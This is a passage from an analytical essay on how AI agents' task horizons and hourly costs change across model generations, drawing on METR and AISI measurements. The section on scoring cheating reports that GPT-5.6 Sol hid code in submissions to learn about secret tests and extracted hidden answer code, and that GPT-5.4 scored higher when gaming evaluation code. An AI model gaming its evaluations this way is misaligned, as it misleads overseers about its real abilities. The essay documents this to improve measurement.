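Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass accounts for this last effect by dividing the cost of an attempt by its probability of success. If the success rate in the fixed-suite example rises from 25% to 75% over the year, the cost per success falls from $20 to about $13, even though the average attempt costs twice as much.

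At the horizon, the probability of success is fixed by definition, so the correction doesn't affect the trend. On the logarithmic scale of the regression,

log₂(c/(p·h)) = log₂(c/h) + log₂(1/p)

The last term is 1 for every model at the 50% horizon and about 0.32 at the 80% horizon. It raises the whole line by that amount without changing the slope. If ε is 1, an attempt has the same hourly cost at both horizons, but each success takes an average of 2 attempts at the 50% horizon and 1.25 at the 80% horizon, so a customer pays less per finished hour by giving the agent shorter tasks.

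Dividing by p gives the cost per success when the agent tries each task once. It also gives the expected cost of retrying until the agent succeeds, but only if every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of earlier attempts. Real agents don't meet this condition. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. Its average success rate was near 50%, but few of the individual tasks had a success rate close to that.

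To illustrate the effect on cost, we assume that the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an independent 50% chance of solving each remaining task on each attempt. We also assume that checking an answer is free and that the customer stops after the first success.

| Attempts allowed | Solved if all retries are independent | Solved in the three-way split | Cost per success in the three-way split |
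|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.0c |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 2.6c |
| 6 | 98% | 66% | 4.5c |

With independent retries, the cost per success would be 2c in every row. In the split case, a larger share of each further round's cost goes to tasks the agent can't do. The second attempt adds one success for every six attempts, and the third adds one for every ten. If a customer keeps retrying every failed task, the total cost grows without limit because a third of the tasks are impossible for the agent.

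METR ran each task only about six times, so the tasks an agent always failed could include some it has a small chance of solving. An agent with a 10% chance fails six times in a row a little more than half the time. Solving such a task takes ten attempts on average, at a cost of 10c. METR points out that Erol and colleagues define the cost-of-pass for each problem separately, which avoids hiding these cases in an average. If an agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, dividing c by the average success rate gives 2c, while the average of the separate costs is about 5.6c.

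The same pattern appears beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that across all 26 AI systems in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, with every run a success or every run a failure. Their baseline curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length. The actual share is probably higher because task length leaves out much of what makes a task difficult for an AI. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

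This can affect the trend as well as the level. If newer models had more tasks near their horizon that they always solve or always fail, retries would help them less, and the cost per success with retries would rise faster than c. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to fit the trend to the cost of single attempts and use each model's repeated runs to calculate the cost of retries separately.

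### How the window changes the answer

A doubling time also depends on which years of data go into it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives T_h for three windows. The last column of the table combines each T_h with an invented T_c of 110 days.

| Models released since | T_h | Growth in a year | Hourly cost if T_c is 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | Doubles every 250 days |
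| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | Doubles every 690 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | Halves every 455 days |

With the same cost trend, hourly cost can appear to rise or fall depending on the window used to fit the horizon's doubling time. The direction is uncertain even within the middle window, because METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, and at 107 days hourly cost would be falling.

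The last two windows give different doubling times partly because only the one that starts in 2023 includes eight months of almost no growth. METR puts the task horizon of GPT-4's March 2023 version at 3.5 minutes and that of its November 2023 version at 3.6. The 2024 figure is also the least certain. METR gives no interval for it, and Kwa and colleagues said they had low confidence in their trend for 2024–2025 because it rested on only seven frontier models.

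These figures date from January 2026, before METR fixed the unintended penalty. The correction lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones, so it should make the doubling times slightly longer. METR has added several models since January, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but its list of updates up to May has no new doubling times by window. *The Customer Is the Builder* refits the trend from 2019 and from 2023, and follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. The rule removes unreliable measurements but can bias the slope. If two models come out in the same month with true horizons of 12 and 20 hours, the fit includes only the 12-hour model, which makes recent growth look slower.

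A single doubling time may not describe the whole period. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data, including a plain exponential, one that accelerates and one that levels off, and all four fitted about equally well. If growth has accelerated, T_h is an average over the window and gets shorter as the window moves forward. The hourly cost trend can still be straight if cost has accelerated at the same rate, so it is worth plotting log₂(c/h) against release date to check for a bend before fitting a line.

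The cost data will probably determine the window, because cost records for older models may be missing or based on prices and scaffolds that no longer exist. An analyst who has costs only for models released since 2024 should refit the horizon trend to those same models, because their horizons grew more than twice as fast as METR's well-known seven-month doubling time implies.

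## What changes between model generations

Prices, scaffolds and METR's methods change along with the models, and a change that affects only the newer models changes the trend's slope. In the worked example with four invented models, hourly cost rose by 0.014 doublings a month, or 12% a year. If the analyst's cost figures for the two newest models were half the correct values, the slope would drop by 0.067 doublings a month, and hourly cost would seem to fall by about 35% a year.

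### Prices and tokens

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with list prices 20% below those of Claude Opus 5, but says the new model is 40% cheaper to run. If both figures apply to the same work, a task costs 60% of what it did, while each token costs 80%. The rest of the saving must come from using about a quarter fewer tokens or from a shift towards cheaper kinds of token. An analyst who multiplied the new list prices by Opus 5's token counts would overestimate the cost of Opus 5.5 by a third, which would make T_c too short. An error of that size in the newest of the four invented models would make hourly cost seem to grow by 34% a year instead of 12%.

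The 40% is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't give the cost at the horizon. If each model's cost is proportional to task length, an attempt at the horizon got cheaper only if the horizon grew by less than two thirds. If it grew by more, c rose even though every task became cheaper. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but on only five tasks, which are too few to fit a success curve, so this evaluation can't show whether c rose or fell.

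**List prices and the cost of serving.** A provider's price includes a margin over what it spends on chips and electricity. List prices accurately measure customers' costs, apart from private discounts, but they are a biased measure of the computation behind those costs whenever margins change. Suppose the cost of serving an attempt at the horizon doubles every 110 days, and over two years the provider's price rises from 1.5 times its cost to 3 times. T_c calculated from list prices would be about 96 days, which is too short. If margins shrank instead, it would be too long.

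The difference between list price and actual cost is largest when a company uses its own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of AI at $2,400 in October, up 62% from September. That figure is based on list prices for customers, and OpenAI's actual cost depends on its margin. The rise doesn't show whether each task cost more or researchers ran more agents.

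**Price tiers.** Providers sell models of several sizes at different prices, and often charge less for slow service and more for fast service. If a provider adds a more expensive size above its old flagship and the new model takes the lead, c jumps. This is a real increase for someone who always buys the best model, but it makes T_c too short for someone who wants to know how the old size has changed. Pricing older models at the standard rate and newer ones at the discounted slow rate makes T_c too long. The slow rate is also a poor guide to what agents cost, because an agent has to wait for each result before taking the next step.

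Anyone can host an open-weight model, so the price depends on the host. METR looks for a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since many of its tasks are private. The cheapest host may not meet both requirements, so METR could pay more than the lowest available price.

**Tokenizers.** A new model may use a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If it splits the same text into 20% more tokens and the price per token stays the same, the text costs 20% more. An analyst who compares price lists misses this increase and overestimates T_c. The dollar cost of actual runs already includes it. A new tokenizer can also affect the horizon, because a budget of 10 million tokens now covers only as much text as 8.3 million did before. If newer agents then run out of tokens on long tasks, the analyst will also overestimate T_h.

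**Caching.** GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. Suppose an attempt uses 2 million tokens of new input, 40 million of repeated input and half a million of output. It costs $45 if caching gives a 90% discount on the repeated input, and $225 if there is no discount. If the records for older models come from scaffolds without caching and those for newer models from scaffolds with it, cost will seem to grow more slowly than it really does, and T_c will be too long. Customers who used to pay full price did save money, but they can only do so once, so the saving doesn't belong in a trend meant for extrapolation.

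**Verbosity.** McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often use fewer output tokens, so applying an older model's token counts to them would overstate their cost and make T_c too short. If the newer model uses more tokens, the error is reversed. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and the horizon and the cost have to come from the same setting. For example, METR measured GPT-5.4's horizon at the "xhigh" setting, so pairing it with the cost of a lower setting would make c too low. If only newer models have the higher settings, that mistake makes T_c too long.

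Changes in verbosity and tokenizers cause errors only when an analyst estimates costs from price lists or token counts. The dollar cost of each run needs no correction, because it already includes the cost of any extra tokens.

### Scaffolds and token limits

METR uses different scaffolds for different models. It first tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, picks a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The options include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This is a sensible way to find the best a model can do, but if scaffolds have improved, part of the growth in horizons comes from them, and T_h is too short as a measure of progress in the models alone. The distinction may not matter to customers, who get the model and the scaffold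 together.

A new scaffold can also raise or lower the cost. A scaffold that keeps the record of the work short makes newer models cheaper to run, which lengthens T_c. If it instead tries several solutions and picks the best, it raises both the horizon and the cost, so the estimates of both doubling times are too short.

Token limits have a similar effect. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. If it gives newer models higher limits as a result, some of the growth in both h and c comes from the limits, and both doubling times are again too short. Keeping the same limit for every generation can make h and c grow too slowly, because a limit that was generous for a model with a one-hour horizon may stop a model with a ten-hour horizon halfway through a task. A consistent rule, such as setting the limit where more tokens hardly help, is better than a constant limit.

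### Changes to METR's measurements

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It moved its runs from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

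Results for two of these models show why an analyst shouldn't mix the versions. The description of AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the original horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Growth between the two | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold |

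Combining GPT-5's value from the original suite with Opus 4.5's from the new one gives 2.3-fold growth, more than either suite shows, which makes T_h too short. The mistake is easy to make because the FAQ on METR's measurements page still uses the older GPT-5 figure.

The March 2026 correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, has a more predictable effect. Uncorrected values make T_h too short and hourly cost too favorable. The effect is small on a long trend but larger over short periods. Three years of growth at a doubling time of 131 days is about 8.4 doublings. A 20% cut at the recent end removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to roughly 136 days. METR (2026) gives the correction as one example of how results depend more on analysis choices as models solve more of the suite.

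Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data, treating the length of each task as uncertain. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. If the agent's cost on each task stayed the same, this would lower hourly cost by 22% to 32%.

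The people METR timed on harder tasks may have been more skilled, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical tester. Since the hardest tasks mostly determine the newest models' horizons, those horizons would be too short and T_h too long.

#### The 16-hour ceiling

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which limits how far an analyst can follow the trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, which is already outside that range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

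The choice of how to handle models above the ceiling affects T_h. Recent growth can look too slow if these models are left out, or if they are entered as exactly 16 hours, since their true horizons may be much longer. Using the raw estimates avoids this bias but gives a lot of influence to very noisy points at the end of the line. Lee points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is twice that for GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier, and that nobody can tell whether this acceleration is real or a statistical artifact.

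A censored regression is a better option. It treats a model above the ceiling as having a horizon of at least 16 hours. This works for T_h but not for hourly cost, because c has to be measured at the horizon. An analyst can still compare the costs of these models on tasks of a fixed length, such as eight hours.

The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update should raise the ceiling, but capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title. Adding the new horizons to a trend from Time Horizon 1.1 would also repeat the problem of mixing task suites, unless the older models have been tested on the new tasks too.

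### How the treatment of cheating changes the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

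METR calculated the task horizon in three ways. It was 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. A third calculation, which presumably excluded those runs, gave 71 hours. Tabbit (2026) lists the confidence intervals. The last column of the table shows the hourly cost if an attempt costs $45, as in the caching example.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Hourly cost |
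|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $3.98 |
| Third treatment | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $0.63 |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – | Under $0.17 |

For the same model, runs and spending, changing the scoring rule changes hourly cost by a factor of about 24, or about 4.6 doublings. The frontier horizon would grow that much in 20 months at a doubling time of 131 days. If the hourly cost of the newest of the four invented models were this uncertain, the slope of hourly cost could shift by 0.23 doublings a month, slightly more than the horizon's growth rate in that example.

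The factor of 24 assumes that the cost of an attempt stays at $45. Under the procedure for c, an analyst would instead read the cost off the fitted line at each horizon. With an elasticity of 1 within the model, the cost would also rise 24-fold, and hourly cost would be the same in all three cases. With an elasticity of 1.5, hourly cost would be almost five times higher at 270 hours than at 11.3. But a cost line extended to 270 hours is a guess, because 270 hours is far past the range where the suite gives reliable results.

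The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR doesn't consider any of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol reliable. The lowest is at least consistent with how METR scored an earlier model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rules and 13 hours if exploits count. The scoring rule changed that result by a factor of 2.3, about a tenth of the factor for GPT-5.6 Sol.

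If newer models cheat more, the way cheating is scored biases T_h. Counting cheating as success, or failing to detect it, makes newer horizons too long and T_h too short. Counting it as failure can make T_h too long, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR believes the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so changing their wording between generations could change the measured horizon.

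An analyst who removes cheating runs from the success curve should also remove them from the cost data. A run that finds the answer in a hidden file probably costs less than one that solves the task, so leaving such runs in the cost regression would likely make c too low for the models that cheat most, and T_c too long.

### Which models enter the trend

METR's trend lines use only the best model at each date, so they leave out models that are slightly less capable but much cheaper. Suppose the leading model has a 10-hour horizon and costs $100 at that horizon, while a competitor has an 8-hour horizon and costs $10. The hourly costs are $10 and $1.25, but the trend includes only the first. This makes the trend's cost level too high for a buyer who would accept the competitor. It also makes T_c too short for that buyer if the price gap between the best model and the next best grows over time.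 The gap can be large, as it was between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Picking the model with the highest measured horizon also tends to favor measurements that are too high by chance. If five models all had a true horizon of 10 hours, and each estimate had an independent error of typically a factor of 1.5, the highest estimate would be about 16 hours on average. With two models, it would be about 12.6 hours. If METR tests more close competitors over time, or its measurements get noisier, this bias grows and makes the estimated T_h too short. The effect should be smaller in practice because the models attempt the same tasks and share much of their error.

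METR also doesn't measure every release, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In early September 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without horizons. METR prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risks, and it publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it is confident in. Models that cheat a lot or solve nearly the whole suite are therefore more likely to be missing, and these are often among the most capable. If their absence makes the recent frontier look lower than it is, the estimated T_h is too long.

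Unreleased models are missing as well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, discusses METR's investigation of research at Anthropic, which estimated how much faster capabilities are advancing than they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The estimate uses Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't translate directly into horizons, but it does suggest that a trend based on public models can miss some of the recent acceleration. Internal models would be difficult to add to the hourly cost trend because they have no list price.

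### What to hold constant

A fair comparison of T_h and T_c needs the following to be the same for every model:

- the task suite, the human times and the method of fitting, with all of METR's corrections applied
- the treatment of cheating, in both the success data and the cost data
- the rules for choosing a scaffold, a reasoning setting and a token limit
- the type of price, such as the standard list price at release, and the assumptions about caching
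- the rule for deciding which models to include, preferably chosen before looking at the costs

A cost comparison between model generations should let the price level, the tokenizer and the amount a model writes vary, because all three affect what a new model costs to use.

The most reliable way to meet these conditions is to rerun the older models alongside the new ones and charge each run at the prices from that model's release. This is impossible once a provider withdraws an old model. Its old horizon can't be reliably converted to the new suite either, because the models that METR measured on both don't share a single conversion factor. Moving to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 56% but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 10%. Leaving out models without a new measurement shortens the trend but avoids mistaking a change of suite for a change in the models.

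## What the cost curves of individual models show

METR's report on GPT-5 includes a chart of time horizon against spending, which Ord used to estimate how hourly cost changes as horizons grow. Each model has a curve instead of a single horizon, because an agent that can spend more on each attempt can complete longer tasks. As in Greenblatt's illustration, both axes are logarithmic and the human curve is nearly straight. The models' curves rise and then flatten, each at a different horizon.

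METR explained how it calculates such curves in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which included a similar chart with tokens in place of dollars. METR runs each model with one token budget. To find the horizon at a smaller number of tokens, it counts every run still unfinished at that point as a failure. METR probably built the dollar chart the same way, in which case the horizontal axis shows the most an attempt could have cost. Some runs finish early, so the average attempt costs less, and hourly costs read off the axis are somewhat too high.

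### Sweet spots and saturation points

Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost on the chart. If an agent's hourly cost is r, its horizon on a budget of c is h = c/r, so

log h = log c − log r

On logarithmic axes, a constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1, and a lower hourly cost moves the line to the left. For each model, Ord found the line that just touches the model's curve. They touch at the model's "sweet spot", the budget at which its hourly cost is lowest.

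Here is the same idea with an invented model:

| Budget per attempt | Horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 minutes | $6 |
| $3 | 60 minutes | $3 |
| $10 | 120 minutes | $5 |
| $30 | 150 minutes | $12 |
| $100 | 165 minutes | $36 |

The sweet spot, where the budget buys the most minutes of horizon per dollar, is at about $3. Tripling the budget from $1 to $3 makes the horizon six times as long, but raising it from $3 to $10 only doubles the horizon. Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, and equates it with the curve's inflection point on linear axes. The inflection point, where one more dollar adds the most minutes, actually comes earlier. The difference doesn't affect his cost figures.

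Beyond the sweet spot the curve flattens gradually, so the plateau has no obvious start. Ord defines the "saturation point" as the point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. There, a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by only 1%, which is an elasticity of 10 within the model. He acknowledges that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary. In the invented example, it puts the saturation point at a budget of roughly $40, while a threshold of a fifth would put it at about $17, where the hourly cost is about half as high. The choice of threshold matters less for a trend, as long as newer and older models have similarly shaped curves.

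The cost at the horizon, c, should come from near the saturation point, because METR tries to measure its published horizons on the plateau. The sweet spot has a lower cost but also a shorter horizon, so an analyst who took costs from the sweet spots would have to calculate T_h from the horizons there too.

### What the models cost

These are Ord's figures for four of the models, which compare with his $120 an hour for a human engineer:

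| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost at or near the full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 or less | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

The $13 for GPT-5 is its hourly cost on 45-minute tasks, so its sweet spot can't be more expensive than that.

Across the models Ord studied, horizons differ by a factor of about 15 and hourly costs at the sweet spot by a factor of about 100. Hourly cost also varies within a single model. Grok 4 costs more than 30 times as much per hour at the start of its plateau as at its sweet spot. o3 costs far less per hour than a person at its sweet spot, but almost three times as much as a person at its full horizon. An attempt at that length costs about $525 and fails half the time. Ord notes that this is a lot to pay, especially when a failed attempt is much worse than no attempt.

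### GPT-5's elasticity

At $13 an hour, a 45-minute task costs GPT-5 about $10. At $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $240. The second task is 2.7 times as long and costs about 25 times as much, so the elasticity within GPT-5 is

log(240/9.75) / log(120/45) ≈ 3.3

At this rate, doubling the horizon takes almost ten times the budget. That is close to the eightfold increase Greenblatt guessed for domains where answers are easy to check. A mistake in the price per token would not change the result, because it would multiply both costs by the same factor, but a mistake in reading the curve would. For example, if GPT-5 cost $20 an hour instead of $13 on 45-minute tasks, the elasticity would be 2.8.

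Comparing doubling times requires the elasticity across generations, T_h/T_c, rather than the elasticity along one model's curve. Only the budget changes along GPT-5's curve, while each new model has its own curve. Suppose a successor reached twice GPT-5's horizon on every budget. Its curve would have the same elasticity of 3.3, but it would reach a four-hour horizon for $240, which is what GPT-5 needs for two hours. The horizon would have doubled between the two models with no increase in cost, so the elasticity across generations would be 0. Reaching four hours with GPT-5 would cost about $2,300 if its curve continued at the same slope, and more if it kept flattening. The two elasticities would be equal only if models had stopped improving and longer horizons came entirely from larger budgets.

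The 3.3 also differs from the slope of the cost regression, although both describe a single model. The regression compares what a model spends on short and long tasks under the same limit, while the chart compares different limits. A customer with a 45-minute task doesn't need the $240 budget, but it would raise the chance of success from 50% to about 70% by METR's formula, using GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

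In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* by Tremlett and Ord (2026), Basil Halperin asked what a one-minute task at 99% reliability would cost, given a model that can do a 70-minute task half the time for $100. Ord answered that it should cost a 70th as much, or $1.43, so he was using an elasticity of 1 between cost and task length. He assumed that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, which gives a 99% chance of success on a task a 70th as long as the 50% horizon. He added that a later analysis by Gus Hamilton fits a falling failure rate, and that its 99% horizons differ from METR's by a factor of 20. The curves in METR's chart are for 50% success, so they provide little information about the price of highly reliable work.

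### How strong Ord's evidence is

Ord plotted horizon against cost twice, once for the models' sweet spots and once for their saturation points. At the sweet spots he found a weak but clear positive correlation, and the models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. He found similar results at the saturation points. He concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that for some models they were already close to human costs. If this continued, practical use would fall further behind METR's trend. Epoch AI objects that all these models were state of the art at release, so the analysis leaves out how much cheaper each level of capability becomes afterwards.

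The correlation between horizon and total cost is weak evidence for this conclusion, because larger tasks use more compute even at a constant hourly cost, as Greenblatt stresses in his Redwood Research post. Only the correlation between horizon and *hourly* cost supports Ord's claim.

That correlation does not establish a trend over time, and Ord notes that his analysis lacks a plot of hourly cost against release date. For the four models in the table, the apparent trend depends on which ones are compared. The lowest hourly cost is $0.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), $40 for o3 (April 2025), $0.40 for Grok 4 (July 2025) and at most $13 for GPT-5 (August 2025). The cost did not change between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4, but it may have risen by as much as 30-fold between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4.

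The two OpenAI models show the opposite pattern, with hourly cost falling by about two thirds in four months. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon in Ord's figures grew from 1.5 hours to 2, while the cost of an attempt fell from about $525 to $240. One pair of models can't establish a falling trend, just as the scatter plots can't establish a rising one. But this pair shows that hourly cost can fall from one generation to the next even if it is higher for models with long horizons as a group.

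Much of the spread in the table is between companies, and Ord himself doubts those differences. He was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than models from Anthropic and xAI. METR's page suggested that its prices for the OpenAI models were still estimates based on the cost of o1, so he thought the true costs could be several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3's sweet spot would be $8 an hour, still 20 times Grok 4's.

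The token chart in the Codex-Max report is a partial check on the dollar figures because it doesn't depend on prices. Ord found that longer horizons went with higher token use there too, but that the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller. He took the smaller gap as evidence that the dollar figures were too high. But OpenAI's tokens could also have been more expensive, which would widen the gap in dollars even if the prices were correct. METR warns against comparing absolute token use between models in this chart, because they ran with different scaffolds and interfaces. In the same chart, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 on small token budgets, so newer models don't always have the better curve, and a comparison at the sweet spot can rank models differently from one at the plateau.

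The ends of the curves are also hard to interpret, because some jump upward just before they stop. Ord took these jumps as a sign that certain models don't give an answer until the last moment, and inferred that they must have been making progress while their curves looked flat. METR's later report explains the jumps in the token chart more simply, as the result of the scaffold reminding a model to submit its solution when it is about to run out of tokens. Some of these runs may have had a working solution long before that, but METR counts them as failures until they end.

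A smaller budget would have triggered the reminder earlier. METR also tells models their token limit, according to METR researcher David Rein in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, so a model with a smaller limit could have planned for it. Cutting off a long run after 1 million tokens is therefore a poor substitute for giving the model a budget of 1 million. The curves probably understate what models can do on small budgets, which makes the early part of each curve look too expensive and the plateau seem to start too late.

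Ord also wanted more models, chosen to be more representative, along with numerical trend lines and correlation coefficients. Without a fitted trend, there is no T_c to compare with T_h and no interval to show whether the rise could be chance. In a February 2026 discussion with Tremlett, answering a question about the cost of safety evaluations, he was more cautious than in his essay and said he had got only "weak evidence of a noisy trend" from METR's limited data. That description seems better, because the chart is convincing evidence that a model's hourly cost climbs steeply as it approaches its full horizon, but much weaker evidence that the climb is getting worse with each generation.

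### Why total spending can't replace the curves

METR's total spending on each model would be simpler to use, but it depends on where METR stops spending. The invented model in the first table costs $12 an hour if the evaluator stops at $30 per attempt and $36 an hour if the evaluator stops at $100, even though the horizon grows by only 10%. The extra $70 helps confirm that the curve has flattened, but most of it isn't part of the cost of reaching the plateau.

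Overspending can distort the trend because the factor varies between models. Ord notes that METR originally published the GPT-5 chart to show that it might have stopped that model before its plateau, so even the total spent on GPT-5 could be too low. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. At a constant price per token, using the whole budget would cost more than six times as much as stopping at 5 million.

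The budget was high partly because METR ran the model through an OpenAI interface that couldn't generate several responses at once, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action. Less than two months earlier, Rein had put the limit for recent models at about 8 million tokens. An analyst who treated these limits as costs would find that cost had quadrupled between September and November, a doubling time of about a month. Over the same stretch of METR's series, the horizon rose 18%, from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to 2 hours 42 minutes for Codex-Max. Hourly cost would seem to have more than tripled, mostly because of the interface and METR's caution.

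Actual token use is a better measure of cost than the token limit, but it has the same weakness. Failed runs may continue until they reach the limit, so a higher limit can raise the average cost without producing more successes. This is why Ord used the shape of each curve to decide where to measure the cost, despite the problems with reading that shape.

### Were agents still ten times cheaper than people?

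Rein described the cost very differently from Ord. In the interview, recorded in late September 2025, Daniel Filan asked whether the cost of longer horizons was fixed or growing with the task. Rein replied that a limit of about 8 million tokens made the longer tasks "at least one order of magnitude cheaper" than paying a person with relevant expertise. He said models were still highly cost-competitive, so cost wasn't METR's biggest concern. In Ord's chart, GPT-5 costs as much as a person on two-hour tasks, and o3 costs far more.

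Rein did not have exact figures and said that caching made them complicated to work out. He estimated that an agent takes roughly 10 to 50 actions on a longer task, with a lot of reasoning before each. In many of METR's scaffolds, the model also proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best. A run that used all 8 million tokens would average between 160,000 and 800,000 tokens per action, though much of that would probably be repeated input.

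Rein's estimate is plausible. At $120 an hour, a person costs $240 for a two-hour task, so the agent can cost at most $24 for the estimate to hold. If the agent uses 8 million tokens, the average price can be at most $3 per million. In the earlier caching example, which used the 2026 prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, the average was about $1 per million with caching and $5 without it. At those prices, the estimate would hold comfortably for two-hour tasks with caching but fail without it. For an eight-hour task using the same number of tokens, the limit is $12 per million, so the estimate would hold either way.

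Ord's figure for GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with an 8-million-token limit. An attempt that costs $240 and uses 8 million tokens averages $30 per million tokens. That is the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens, but most of an agent's tokens are usually input, which is cheaper. Either METR gave GPT-5 a much larger budget than Rein remembered, or the estimated prices in the chart were too high, as Ord suspected. If they were ten times too high, GPT-5 would cost $12 an hour on two-hour tasks, which would resolve the disagreement.

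The two accounts already agree about Grok 4, which isn't affected by the doubts about OpenAI's prices. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, which is 11% of Ord's human wage and close to the tenfold difference Rein described. The accounts directly conflict over o3 and GPT-5.

Part of the remaining difference may come from the tasks. A fixed token limit caps the cost of an attempt at the same amount for every task, while the human cost grows with task length. Even at Ord's price of $240, a GPT-5 attempt would cost a quarter as much as a person on an eight-hour task and a tenth as much on a 20-hour one. But GPT-5 usually fails tasks this long. METR's formula gives it about a one-in-four chance at eight hours, so an attempt at a quarter of the human price would cost about as much per success as hiring the person. Rein compared the cost of running the agent with the cost of a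 person who completes the task, which understates the agent's relative cost most on the tasks it is least likely to solve.

Rein and Ord could also both be right, since Rein's statement is about the level of costs at one time and Ord's main claim is about their direction. If agents cost 1% as much as people one year and 10% the next, Rein's description would be accurate in both years, even though hourly cost had risen tenfold. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra compute. He thought it would then be very important to measure the best success rate available at each cost.

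## Experiments that vary the compute budget

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took the kind of measurements Rein had in mind, but with budgets in tokens instead of dollars. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI give the fullest account of the method.

### How the experiments worked

McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment tests Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model made ten attempts at up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. All six used the same ReAct scaffold, prompts and token limits, which removes several of the differences between generations that complicate METR's series. They also reuse AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 short cybersecurity exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and for five models on The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise with a limit of 100 million.

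The limits count everything a model reads and writes, including its reasoning. When the record of the work passes 130,000 tokens, the model replaces the older part with a summary, so a run can involve more text than the model can take in at once.

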